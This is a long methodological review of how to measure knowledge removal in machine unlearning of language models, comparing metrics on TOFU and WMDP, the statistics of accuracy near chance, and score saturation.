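None of the 60 models has been through unlearning, so none has learned to suppress knowledge it still has. To cover that case, Dorna and colleagues used eight methods to make about 400 unlearned models, then altered the models and measured how each metric's value changed.

One alteration was 4-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. It adds no information about the invented authors. If a metric finds more knowledge after quantization than before, its earlier low value was misleading. The formula is

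Q = min( score before / score after, 1 )

A score that rises from 0.20 to 0.25 gives a Q of 0.8. A score that falls to 0.10 gives a Q of 1, because Q penalises only rises. The paper appears to swap the "before" and "after" labels in the formula. As printed, the formula would penalise falls, which contradicts the surrounding explanation.

The other alteration was relearning. The researchers trained each unlearned model on the whole forget set for one pass, and did the same with a retain-only model. Both scores should rise, and a much larger rise in the unlearned model counts against the metric's earlier low value:

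R = min( rise in the retain-only model / rise in the unlearned model, 1 )

If the retain-only model goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and the unlearned model from 0.12 to 0.52, R is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5.

These averages include only models in which removal might appear to have succeeded. Dorna and colleagues dropped every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, and every model that still scored as having the knowledge on the metric under test. Their cutoff for that score was the value that best sorted the original 60 models. For quantization, they used only models unlearned at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, because earlier work had found that quantization has the most effect after unlearning at low rates.

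This filter is sensible, but it means each metric is tested on its own set of models. A metric with a strict cutoff is tested on fewer and more thoroughly changed models than one with a loose cutoff, so two metrics may differ in robustness partly because they were tested on different models.

The researchers also tried reading answers from a middle layer of the network. Almost every metric scored close to 1 for robustness on this test, so they left it out of the totals. They defined a metric's robustness as the harmonic mean of Q and R, and its overall score as the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

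| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
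| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranked first overall because it had no poor scores, though it was not the most faithful metric. The membership-inference scores are nearly as faithful as the truth ratio, but they rise sharply after quantization, and Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. Paraphrased probability has the best relearning result but the worst faithfulness. Robustness means little without faithfulness, because a metric that always returned the same number would look even more robust.

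### A score taken from the model's internal activations

All 12 of these metrics use the model's output. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which instead uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

It needs three models: the original one that knows the facts, a retain-only model, and the unlearned model. All three process the same question with its correct answer. The evaluator then takes the activations of one layer from the retain-only model and puts them into the original model, at the positions where it predicts the words that carry the fact. The rest of the original model runs as usual. If that layer normally carries the fact, the log-probability of those words drops. The evaluator repeats the swap with activations from the unlearned model and compares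 the two drops:

layer ratio = (drop with the unlearned model's activations) / (drop with the retain-only model's activations)

The ratio is limited to between 0 and 1. UDS averages it over layers, weighting each layer by the drop from the retain-only model and leaving out layers where that drop is 0.05 or less. A value of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as little help as those of a model that never had the fact, while 0 means the original model can still recover the fact from them.

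In one case, the fact was that an invented author writes historical fiction, and the unlearned model had been trained to prefer the answer "I don't know." At layer 13, the retain-only activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's activations lowered it by only 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The UDS for that question was 0.21. The logit lens, an older technique that converts a layer's activations directly into word probabilities, gave 0.80 on the same scale, which suggested that the fact was mostly gone. At the last layer, however, both techniques gave 0.25. The fact still strongly affected the output, which supports the UDS reading.

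Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 metrics on the same 1-billion-parameter model and forget set, again with 30 models in each group. For robustness they used 150 unlearned models from eight methods. UDS came first overall:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
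| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |

UDS has an advantage in this test because it measures distance from a retain-only model, and the 30 models without the facts all had the same 180 authors in their training data as that model. But comparison with a retain-only model does not guarantee a good result. CKA, which compares the overall geometry of a model's activations with that of the retain-only model, had a faithfulness of only 0.648 and a relearning score of 0.013.

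UDS is practical for small models, taking 19 seconds per 1-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, less than the group of memorization metrics. Without a retain-only model, the evaluator can still measure the drop caused by the unlearned model's activations. This drop ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it lacks the fixed scale from 0 to 1. UDS cannot show over-unlearning, because any ratio above 1 counts as 1. So far, only TOFU results support the metric.

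### Whether the order of the older metrics held

Lee, Kim and Jo included all 12 of the earlier metrics, so their study partly replicates the earlier work. The metrics ranked almost the same on faithfulness in both studies, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The truth ratio was again the best of the 12 and paraphrased probability again the worst. Individual scores changed more, with exact memorization falling from 0.90 to 0.82 and ROUGE from 0.79 to 0.72.

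The overall ranking was much less stable, with a rank correlation of only about 0.4. Extraction strength stayed first among the 12 metrics, but the truth ratio fell from a tie for third to ninth, and paraphrased ROUGE finished last after its score fell from 0.72 to 0.21.

These overall scores are not directly comparable, because Lee, Kim and Jo changed the robustness formulas. They objected that the original ones reward a metric when its value drops for a bad reason. Quantization can make a model write worse, for example, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows. Their versions penalise changes in both directions:

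Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned − rise in retain-only| / (|rise in unlearned| + |rise in retain-only|)

The fall from 0.20 to 0.10 that used to score 1 now scores 0.67.

The new formulas do not explain why ROUGE's relearning score fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute the low value to unlearned models that recovered much faster than the retain-only model. But in that case the new formula gives higher scores than the old one. An unlearned model that gains twice as much as the retain-only model scores 0.67 under the new formula and 0.5 under the old, so the old formula would have given ROUGE an even lower score on these models. The more likely cause is the set of unlearned models, which came from a different range of training settings, or some detail in how the two teams computed ROUGE.

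For a small model fine-tuned on TOFU, a second team's results give some support to both the faithfulness ranking and the good performance of extraction strength. The robustness figures depend heavily on the choice of unlearned models to test.

### A different order with images and text

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that take both images and text. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is much larger than a small model, and a benchmark of personal profiles with pictures. Their two groups of models followed the same plan, each with three versions of the data and five learning rates.

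BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, ranked first of 13 metrics with an overall score of 0.950. ROUGE-L came second with 0.921, and the truth ratio third with 0.896. Extraction strength was not among the 13, so these results are not evidence for or against its first place elsewhere.

Seven metrics appear in all three studies, and their faithfulness can be compared directly:

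| Metric | Text, 1B, 2025 | Text, 1B, 2026 | Images and text, 7B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

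The two text studies rank the metrics in nearly the same order, but the ranking is completely different for images. Probability and ROUGE, which were among the weakest of the seven metrics on text, are the two strongest on images. The model, its size, the type of data and the questions all differed too, so the results don't show which of these changed the ranking.

The robustness scores in this study are mostly higher, partly because Chen and colleagues reversed every metric before computing Q, so that higher values meant more successful unlearning. Suppose a knowledge score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 after quantization. The original formula gives 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. On the reversed scale, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and Q is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. BLEU's quantization score of 0.998 is therefore much less impressive than it would be in the table for the text model.

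The relearning formula uses differences, so reversing the scale does not affect it. The problem with the relearning score may be that the model had little knowledge to recover. In the paper's separate comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on everything filled in 13.5% of the forget-set blanks correctly and had a ROUGE-L score of 0.242. The retain-only model filled in 12.5% correctly and scored 0.207. If the unlearned models in the robustness test started from a similar model, they had hardly any hidden knowledge that could come back quickly, and a relearning score near 1 would be easy to get.

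The high rank of BLEU and ROUGE is thus weak evidence that either suits a small text model. The faithfulness results are more informative because they do not depend on the quantization formula. They show that a metric can separate models well in one setting and poorly in another, so an evaluator using a new model and dataset should repeat the faithfulness test there instead of copying a ranking from TOFU.

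### What the test leaves out

The facts in the two text studies are invented, and the models learned them in five or ten passes over a small dataset. This may favour extraction strength and exact memorization, which check whether a model can continue one particular sentence, because TOFU supplies such a sentence for every fact. A fact from pretraining may have appeared in hundreds of wordings, none of them the obvious one to test. Dorna and colleagues accept that TOFU and similar benchmarks may not reflect how models really learn and unlearn. Someone who trains small models from scratch could make the test more realistic by leaving chosen documents out of the pretraining data of half the models, much as Roland and colleagues did for their filtered models.

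The harmonic mean is also a choice, and it pulls a score towards its lowest component, so one bad result can outweigh two good ones. In the first table, the truth ratio and paraphrased probability tie at 0.73, but with ordinary averages at both steps they would score 0.81 and 0.75. Extraction strength and exact memorization would still come first and second. In the second study, the truth ratio's score would rise from 0.54 to 0.78. Someone who will never release the model's weights may not care about relearning, and for them the truth ratio could be the better metric. Reporting the three components separately lets readers decide how much each one matters.

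Relearning robustness depends on how long the relearning lasts. One pass over 400 questions in batches of 32 is only 13 updates to the weights. In the earlier example, the retain-only model rose from 0.10 to 0.30 and the unlearned model from 0.12 to 0.52, which gave an R of 0.5. If training continued until both reached 0.95, the rises would be 0.85 and 0.83 and R would be 1, although neither the metric nor the hidden knowledge would have changed. With very little training, both rises would be close to zero and their ratio would be mostly noise. It would be safer to compute R at several points during relearning and report every value.

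For unlearning, the most important limitation of faithfulness is that it does not test partial removal. It compares models that learned all the facts with models that learned none of them, while unlearned models often fall somewhere between. A metric that returned 0.9 for any model with at least a trace of the knowledge and 0.1 for all others would have a perfect faithfulness of 1, but it could not distinguish a model that had lost most of the knowledge from one that had lost none.

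Lee, Kim and Jo began testing metrics this way, but only for UDS. They scored 1-billion-parameter models trained without different shares of the forget set. A model trained without 10% of it scored 0.153, and one trained without 50% scored 0.496. The model trained on all of the forget set scored 0.002 and the one trained on none of it scored 1.000, but these values follow from the definition of UDS because those two models set its scale.

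The two middle values are close to the right proportions, but the test is easier than it looks because each of these models had full knowledge of some authors and none of others. Any metric that scores single questions correctly will produce about the right average. Unlearning can also weaken every fact a little, or work on some questions and fail on others. One model trained to answer "I don't know" had a UDS of 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, less than 0.05 on every other type, and 0.076 overall.

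A stronger test would use two series of models. In the first, the share of forget-set authors included in the training data would rise in steps from none to all. In the second, every model would train on all the authors but for a different number of passes, so that knowledge of each fact would range from weak to strong. A metric that can grade partial removal should rise steadily along both series. Models this small need only modest compute. Dorna and colleagues report that an experiment with their 1-billion-parameter model takes 15 minutes and 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. If a training run takes about that long, ten models for each series would need roughly five hours in total.

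## Multiple-choice accuracy when a small model starts near chance

Dorna and colleagues' faithfulness test used 60 models that had either learned the forget-set facts or never seen them. A small model may know so little about a subject before unlearning that it already resembles the models that never saw the facts, in which case no metric can show much removal. Evaluators should therefore first compare the untouched model's score with chance. Chance is 25% on four-choice questions, so perfect removal would lower the score of a model that starts at 30% by only five percentage points.

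A model that guesses will rarely score exactly 25%. On n four-choice questions,

standard error at chance = √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

The standard error of a guessing model's score is 1.2 percentage points on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, 1.0 on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions and 2.1 on the 408 chemistry questions. About 97.5% of guessing models would score below 27.4% on biology, 26.9% on cybersecurity and 29.2% on chemistry. A starting score below these values is no evidence that the model knows anything about the subject.

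### Where small models start on WMDP

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, published starting scores for 78 general-purpose models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters (their text says 68, but the table lists 78). These are the ten smallest:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 43.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
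| Phi-1.5 | 52.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B Chat | 48.8 | 32.8 | 33.5 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 50.4 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8B | 47.9 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | 45.2 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 46.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 48.8 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 48.3 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| Phi-2 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

All ten models have a usable range of at least 18 points on biology. On cybersecurity the range is only 6.5 to 12.6 points, depending on the model, and the smallest model's chemistry score could come from guessing. Training on code does not necessarily help with the cybersecurity questions. Liu and colleagues also tested two code models with 3 billion parameters, which scored 29.2% and 32.1% on those questions.

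The models in this table date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models of the same size may well start higher, but researchers still use some of the old ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on Phi-1.5, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. Before unlearning, it scored 53.3% on biology and 33.4% on cybersecurity, about half a point above the earlier figures.

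Published starting scores give a rough guide, but they can't replace a measurement on the evaluator's own set-up. Four published scores for the untouched Zephyr-7B range from 63.7% to 65.5% on biology and from 42.9% to 44.5% on cybersecurity. Some of that spread comes from the benchmark shrinking from 4,157 questions in the first version of WMDP to 3,668 in the later one. Li and colleagues also warn that language models are sensitive to prompt layout. The 1.6-point spread on cybersecurity is small for Zephyr-7B, but it is a fifth of Phi-1.5's usable range on that subject.

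Comparing starting scores across papers can also reveal errors. Wang and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity before unlearning. Liu and colleagues report 72.9% and 47.7% for the same model, so the two starting scores are probably swapped in Wang and colleagues' newer paper. This affects the result for RMU, which left the model at 46.9% on biology. RMU barely changed the biology score if the printed starting score is right, but it removed about half of the usable range if the scores were swapped.

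### The share removed and its error

To compare models with different starting scores, an evaluator can express the drop as a share of the usable range:

share removed = (start − after) / (start − chance)

If one model falls from 30% to 26% on the 1,273 biology questions and another falls from 65% to 33%, the first has lost 4 of its 5 points above chance (25%) and the second has lost 32 of its 40. The share removed is 80% for both.

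The two results are far from equally reliable. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then approximately

standard error of the share = √( SE(after)² + (1 − share)² × SE(start)² ) / (start − chance)

where SE is the standard error of each score. All four scores have standard errors between 1.2 and 1.4 points. Dividing by a usable range of 5 points gives a standard error of about 25 points for the first model, so its 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 49 points. For the second model the interval is 80% plus or minus 7. The approximation is also rough when the usable range is this small. Fieller's method, which is designed for ratios, puts the first model's share anywhere between 16% and 131%.

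Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses. At 30%, it knows about 85 of the 1,273 answers and guesses another 297 correctly. After unlearning, it scores 26%, which is 51 fewer correct answers, but luck in the two tests can easily change that difference by 20 in either direction. The model that started at 65% knew about 679 answers, and luck matters much less when it loses more than 500 of them.

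Treating the errors as independent probably makes these intervals a little too wide, because both tests use the same questions and some lucky guesses will recur. But the intervals also leave out the variation across training and unlearning runs, which makes them too narrow in that respect.

After complete removal, the formula reduces to the standard error at chance divided by the usable range. An evaluator can use this to check whether a model is suitable before running the experiment. Estimating the share removed to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires a usable range of about 24 points on biology, 19 on cybersecurity and 42 on chemistry, which means starting scores of about 49%, 44% and 67%. Five of the ten small models reach the biology score, two of them only just. None of the ten reaches the cybersecurity score, and none of the 78 models reaches the chemistry score.

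More questions would help, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the usable range. Testing a model that starts at 30% accuracy would take about 28,800 questions for the same precision.

### Other ways to score 25%

The formula assumes that a lower score means less knowledge, but one of Liu and colleagues' baselines is a counterexample. They instructed each model not to answer the questions correctly, and Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat fell from 43.1% to 25.8% on biology. By the formula, 96% of its knowledge was removed, although its weights were unchanged. The same instruction had little effect on the 1.8-billion-parameter model from the same family, which fell from 45.2% to 42.8%.

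Liu and colleagues' own method also leaves the weights unchanged. A separate classifier flags prompts about the unwanted subject, and the method corrupts the numerical form of those prompts before the model processes them. With this method, all 78 models scored between 22.8% and 27.2% on biology. Liu and colleagues designed it for models that users can access only through an interface. Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the classifier, so these scores don't measure whether knowledge was removed from the model.

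A model can also score near 25% by always choosing the same letter. In Liu and colleagues' table, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat and the much larger StableBeluga2 all scored 24.1% on biology, 26.5% on chemistry and 24.6% on cybersecurity under the corrupted prompts. Three unrelated sets of guesses would be unlikely to match on all three scores. More likely, all three models chose the same letter for every question, and that letter was the correct answer to 24.1% of the biology questions.

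The same tendency produced a score well above 25% on another test. Liu and colleagues unlearned economics and tested the models on questions from MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on many subjects. Several models scored exactly 35.8%. The researchers found that the corrupted prompts had pushed the models towards D, which was correct for about 35% of the economics questions. Someone who compared 35.8% with 25% would have concluded that a good deal of knowledge remained.

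An evaluator can detect a preference for one answer letter by counting how often the model chooses each letter. A more thorough check is to ask every question four times, with the correct option in each position once. A model that always chooses D then scores exactly 25%. It may still have the knowledge, because a strong enough preference for D can outweigh what it knows. The evaluator can often find out by subtracting each letter's average log-probability from its log-probability on each question, then picking the letter with the highest result.

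Trouble with the answer format can also look like missing knowledge. Because the evaluator takes the most probable letter as the answer, a model that can no longer use the format still gets about a quarter of the questions right by chance. Very small models may be unable to connect facts they have learned to the right letter even before unlearning, in which case their low starting scores understate their knowledge.

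Accuracy can also stay high in a model that has become useless for conversation. In the first version of Li and colleagues' experiments, an unlearning method called LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy only from 65.5% to 59.5%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

### Telling removal from general damage

A badly damaged model also guesses. Wang and colleagues report enough results for Phi-1.5 to separate the two cases. The shares below apply the same formula to their scores, including those on MMLU, where a loss is unwanted:

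| Method | Biology removed | Cybersecurity removed | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 105% | 102% | 102% |
| ME+GD | 100% | 78% | 84% |
| UUE | 45% | 60% | 12% |
| UUE-L | 41% | 49% | 14% |
| RMU | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | −79% | 26% |
| NPO | 10% | 29% | 16% |

ME+GD trains the model towards uniform predictions on forget-set text while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. Wang and colleagues' own methods, UUE and UUE-L, insert small trainable layers into the middle of the network and leave the original weights unchanged.

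Judged by WMDP accuracy alone, gradient ascent would rank first, with 23.7% on biology and 24.9% on cybersecurity. But its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 43.9% to 24.6%, so the model had lost everything these tests can measure. ME+GD did nearly as much damage. NPO lost a slightly larger share of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU than on biology, so its removal is hard to call selective. The MMLU score in this paper focuses on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so some of the MMLU loss may come from unlearning that spread to neighbouring subjects.

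Gradient difference raised the cybersecurity score from 33.4% to 40.0%, an increase of more than four standard errors, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain it. The model may have learned the answer format better by training on the retain set, or the figure may be wrong. Either way, the single starting score of 33.4% was an unreliable estimate of how much cybersecurity the model knew.

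The cybersecurity scores also have wide margins of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 26 points for UUE's 60%, compared with 11 points for its 45% on biology.

General damage can look like successful forgetting on other metrics too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. When asked about the jobs of an invented author's parents, the model repeated the word "always". The probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE-L score and a version of the truth ratio in which lower means more forgotten were all 0.00. Anyone reading that answer would have noticed the problem, so it makes sense to read some answers before trusting any average.

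### Scores below chance

A score slightly below 25% is usually sampling noise. The biology score of 23.7% after gradient ascent is about one standard error below chance. Such scores put the calculated share of knowledge removed above 100%, although the model has not lost more than it had. Evaluators who average several runs should keep these values, because capping them at 100% while leaving the low values unchanged would bias the average downwards.

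A model that scores far below chance must still have something in it that identifies the correct answers, because it could not consistently avoid them otherwise. Suppose that a model picks a wrong option whenever it knows the right one and guesses otherwise. If it knows a fraction k of the answers, its accuracy is 0.25 × (1 − k). A score of 15% would then imply that it still knows 40% of the answers, yet its loss would exceed 100% under the formula for usable range lost.

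There are simpler explanations to rule out first. The model may favour a letter that is rarely correct, or the evaluator may be extracting letters from written answers and counting every unreadable answer as wrong. If 40% of the answers are unreadable and the rest are guesses, the score is also 15%.

### Questions that the options give away

Calculating the share removed also assumes that a model without the knowledge would score 25%. Such a model can score higher if the right answer to some questions stands out. The right answer may be the longest and most carefully qualified option, or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. A model can learn these patterns from any collection of exam questions.

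These clues can have a large effect on the formula's result. If a model without the knowledge would score 35% on a test because of them, then a model that falls from 45% to 35% after unlearning has lost all the relevant knowledge. But the formula puts the share removed at 50%, because it uses 25% as the floor. An evaluator who kept training the model towards 25% would be over-unlearning, in this case by teaching it to ignore clues in the wording.

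*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data, uses two altered versions of the WMDP biology questions. The filtered version leaves out questions that models can answer from the options alone. In the cloze version, the model sees the question without the options, and the evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to the text of each option as a continuation.

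Each version has drawbacks. Filtering increases the standard error because it leaves fewer questions. If half of the 1,273 questions remained, the standard error at chance would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 points. The cloze version suits small models because they do not need to understand lettered options, but it cannot use questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. An option's probability also depends on how common its words are.

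Without needing a new benchmark, an evaluator can show the untouched model only the four answer options, without the question, and record its accuracy. If the result is clearly above 25%, some of the usable range reflects clues in the options rather than knowledge. This test is especially useful for the biology questions in WMDP because small models score much higher on them than on the other two parts, and their starting scores alone don't show whether they know more biology or are better at spotting the answer.

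### Replacing accuracy with probabilities

If the gap between the model's starting accuracy and chance is too small, the easiest fix is to keep the same questions and score them differently. Unlike accuracy, probability and loss can change even when the model's top-ranked option stays the same.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much this helps with ordinary benchmarks. They used 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models, the smallest with 60 million parameters. Their question was whether experiments on small models can predict which training data will be best for a larger one. They define

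signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / (average score)

noise = (standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few saved checkpoints) / (average of those scores)

A high ratio of signal to noise means that the differences between models are large compared with the fluctuations during a single training run. They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes)

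which is a form of loss on the correct answer. For models with 1 billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Gains were often larger on tasks that small models can barely do. On MBPP, a test of short programming problems, the ratio went from 2.0 to 41.8.

The higher ratio usually led to better predictions. Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 training datasets with 150-million-parameter models and checked how many pairs of datasets kept the same order with 1-billion-parameter models. Using bits per byte instead of accuracy improved this agreement on 90.0% of the benchmarks. Agreement rose from 83.3% to 95.0% on ARC Challenge, and from 89.0% to 92.0% on MMLU, where accuracy already did well. Bits per byte also reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score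 from small models on 73.3% of the benchmarks.

A better signal-to-noise ratio didn't always lead to better decisions or predictions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the ratio doubled but the agreement fell slightly, from 73.3% to 72.7%. On the reading test SQuAD, the error in predicting the larger model's performance rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

None of these experiments involved unlearning. The signal came from models trained on different data, all of them trained to predict text well. An unlearning method may lower the probability of the correct answer directly, or it may damage the model so that every answer becomes improbable. Bits per byte would rise in both cases. Like any loss, bits per byte needs a retain-only model for comparison, and WMDP has none.

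As a compromise, the evaluator can divide the probability of the correct option by the total for all four options, as Maini and colleagues do for some TOFU questions, and average the result over the test. This score still has a known floor, because a model without the knowledge should average 25% if the options contain no clues and the evaluator rotates their positions. Its standard error can be much smaller than that of accuracy. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 1,273 questions, its standard error is 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for a guessing model's accuracy. But a model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the options will also start closer to 25% on this score than on accuracy, so the evaluator has to check whether the gap between the starting score and 25% has shrunk more than the error.

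### Choosing different questions

A small model would score further above chance on easier questions, leaving more room to measure a drop after unlearning, but those questions may no longer test the knowledge that someone wants removed. WMDP's questions already stand in for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues tested whether they are a good substitute by using 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B had similar accuracy on the withheld and published questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the use of WMDP, though with only 122 questions the standard error at chance is nearly 4 percentage points. Easier questions would need a similar check.

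They are also closer to the knowledge that the model should keep. In the first version of Li and colleagues' experiments, unlearning mostly preserved Zephyr-7B's accuracy on college biology but greatly reduced its accuracy on introductory virology. An evaluator who put introductory virology in the forget set would count the same drop as a success.

Selecting a better subset of existing questions can help without making them easier. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 had a higher combined ratio than the whole test. Using only those subjects improved agreement between small and larger models by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the discarded questions were faulty. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

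Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly before unlearning raises its starting score to 100%, but much of the room for that score to fall reflects lucky guesses rather than knowledge. For example, the model that scored 30% answered 85 questions from knowledge and another 297 by guessing. If the evaluator keeps those 382 questions and asks them again with the options shuffled, the model still gets the first 85 right but only about a quarter of the others, so its score falls to about 42% without any unlearning.

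To avoid this, the evaluator can select questions with one set of wordings and option orders and measure the starting score with another. This removes most of the lucky guesses from the starting score, so the gap between that score and chance mostly reflects what the model knows. The result applies only to knowledge the model had at the start, which is the only knowledge it could lose.

### Teaching the facts or using a larger model

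Fine-tuning the model on the facts before removing them leaves far more room for its score to fall. Phi-1.5 starts less than 9 points above chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Liu and colleagues report that, after training on TOFU, the same model gave the correct answers in the 5% forget set an average length-normalised probability of 0.93, compared with 0.14 for the retain-only model. The retain-only model also provides a floor, so none has to be assumed.

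An evaluator could do the same with real documents. *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a graduate lecture or as a multiple-choice exam on details likely to be unique to that document. The evaluator could use such material to teach a small model and then test it, as long as the test questions stay out of the training data. This would still measure the removal of recently taught facts rather than of knowledge from pretraining.

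A larger model avoids that problem but allows fewer runs for the same compute. Scores in the Qwen1.5 family indicate how large the model might have to be. On cybersecurity, the versions with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters start at 37.9%, 42.3% and 46.7%. Only the 14-billion-parameter version starts at least 19 points above chance, the range needed to measure complete removal to within 10 points. On chemistry, which has 408 questions, that precision needs a starting score of 67%, and even the 110-billion-parameter version starts at 58.3%.

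## Scores that stop moving near zero or at their limit

Multiple-choice accuracy is uninformative near 25%. Among the other common scores, ROUGE levels off above zero, extraction strength can fall to zero after a small change, and forget quality has a minimum that depends on the number of questions. A score at such a limit is saturated. If two models are both at the limit, any difference between their scores is mostly noise or favours the model that unlearning has damaged more.

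### How low ROUGE and exact memorization can go

A model that knows nothing about the forget set still scores above zero on ROUGE, because the correct answers share words with the questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its method, GUARD-IT, rotates the model's activations at one layer whenever a question resembles the forget set, without changing its weights. When asked about the writing process of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors, Llama-3.2-1B with GUARD-IT replied that his process "has been quite private about his personal habits and preferences".

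The reply contains none of the facts in the correct answer, but it repeats the author's name and the words "writing process". Seven of the correct answer's 48 words appear in the reply in the same order (counting "Al-Kuwaiti" as two words), which gives a ROUGE-L recall of 0.15. With a 20-word correct answer, the same seven matches would have given 0.35. To score much lower, the model would have to refuse, change the subject or write gibberish, and none of these would mean it had forgotten more.

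Exact memorization levels off at an even higher score. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *TULIP* that a retain-only Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted 61% of the answer tokens in TOFU's 5% forget set, although it had never been trained on that set. When they copied in activations from a model trained on all of TOFU, it predicted every token correctly. The usable range on this set is therefore 0.61 to 1.00, so a method that lowers exact memorization to 0.30 has over-unlearned.

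### Probability and extraction strength near zero

The beekeeper sentence shows how differently the scores behave once unlearning goes too far. Suppose two more models are damaged, and one gives each of the six words a probability of 0.001 while the other gives each a probability of 0.000001.

| Score | After unlearning | Retain-only | Damaged | Badly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
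| Probability of the whole answer | 0.03 | 0.006 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Loss | 0.59 | 0.86 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

Extraction strength reached zero as soon as "teacher" became more likely than "beekeeper", and further damage cannot lower it. The average over 400 questions falls more gradually because their scores reach zero at different times. Once most scores are zero, the average no longer distinguishes a careful edit from an edit that ruined the model.

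On an ordinary plot, the probabilities of both damaged models look like zero, but loss keeps rising. The unlearned model's loss of 0.59 is close to the retain-only value of 0.86, while the damaged models' losses are far above it. A few extreme questions can dominate an average loss, so it helps to report the median as well.

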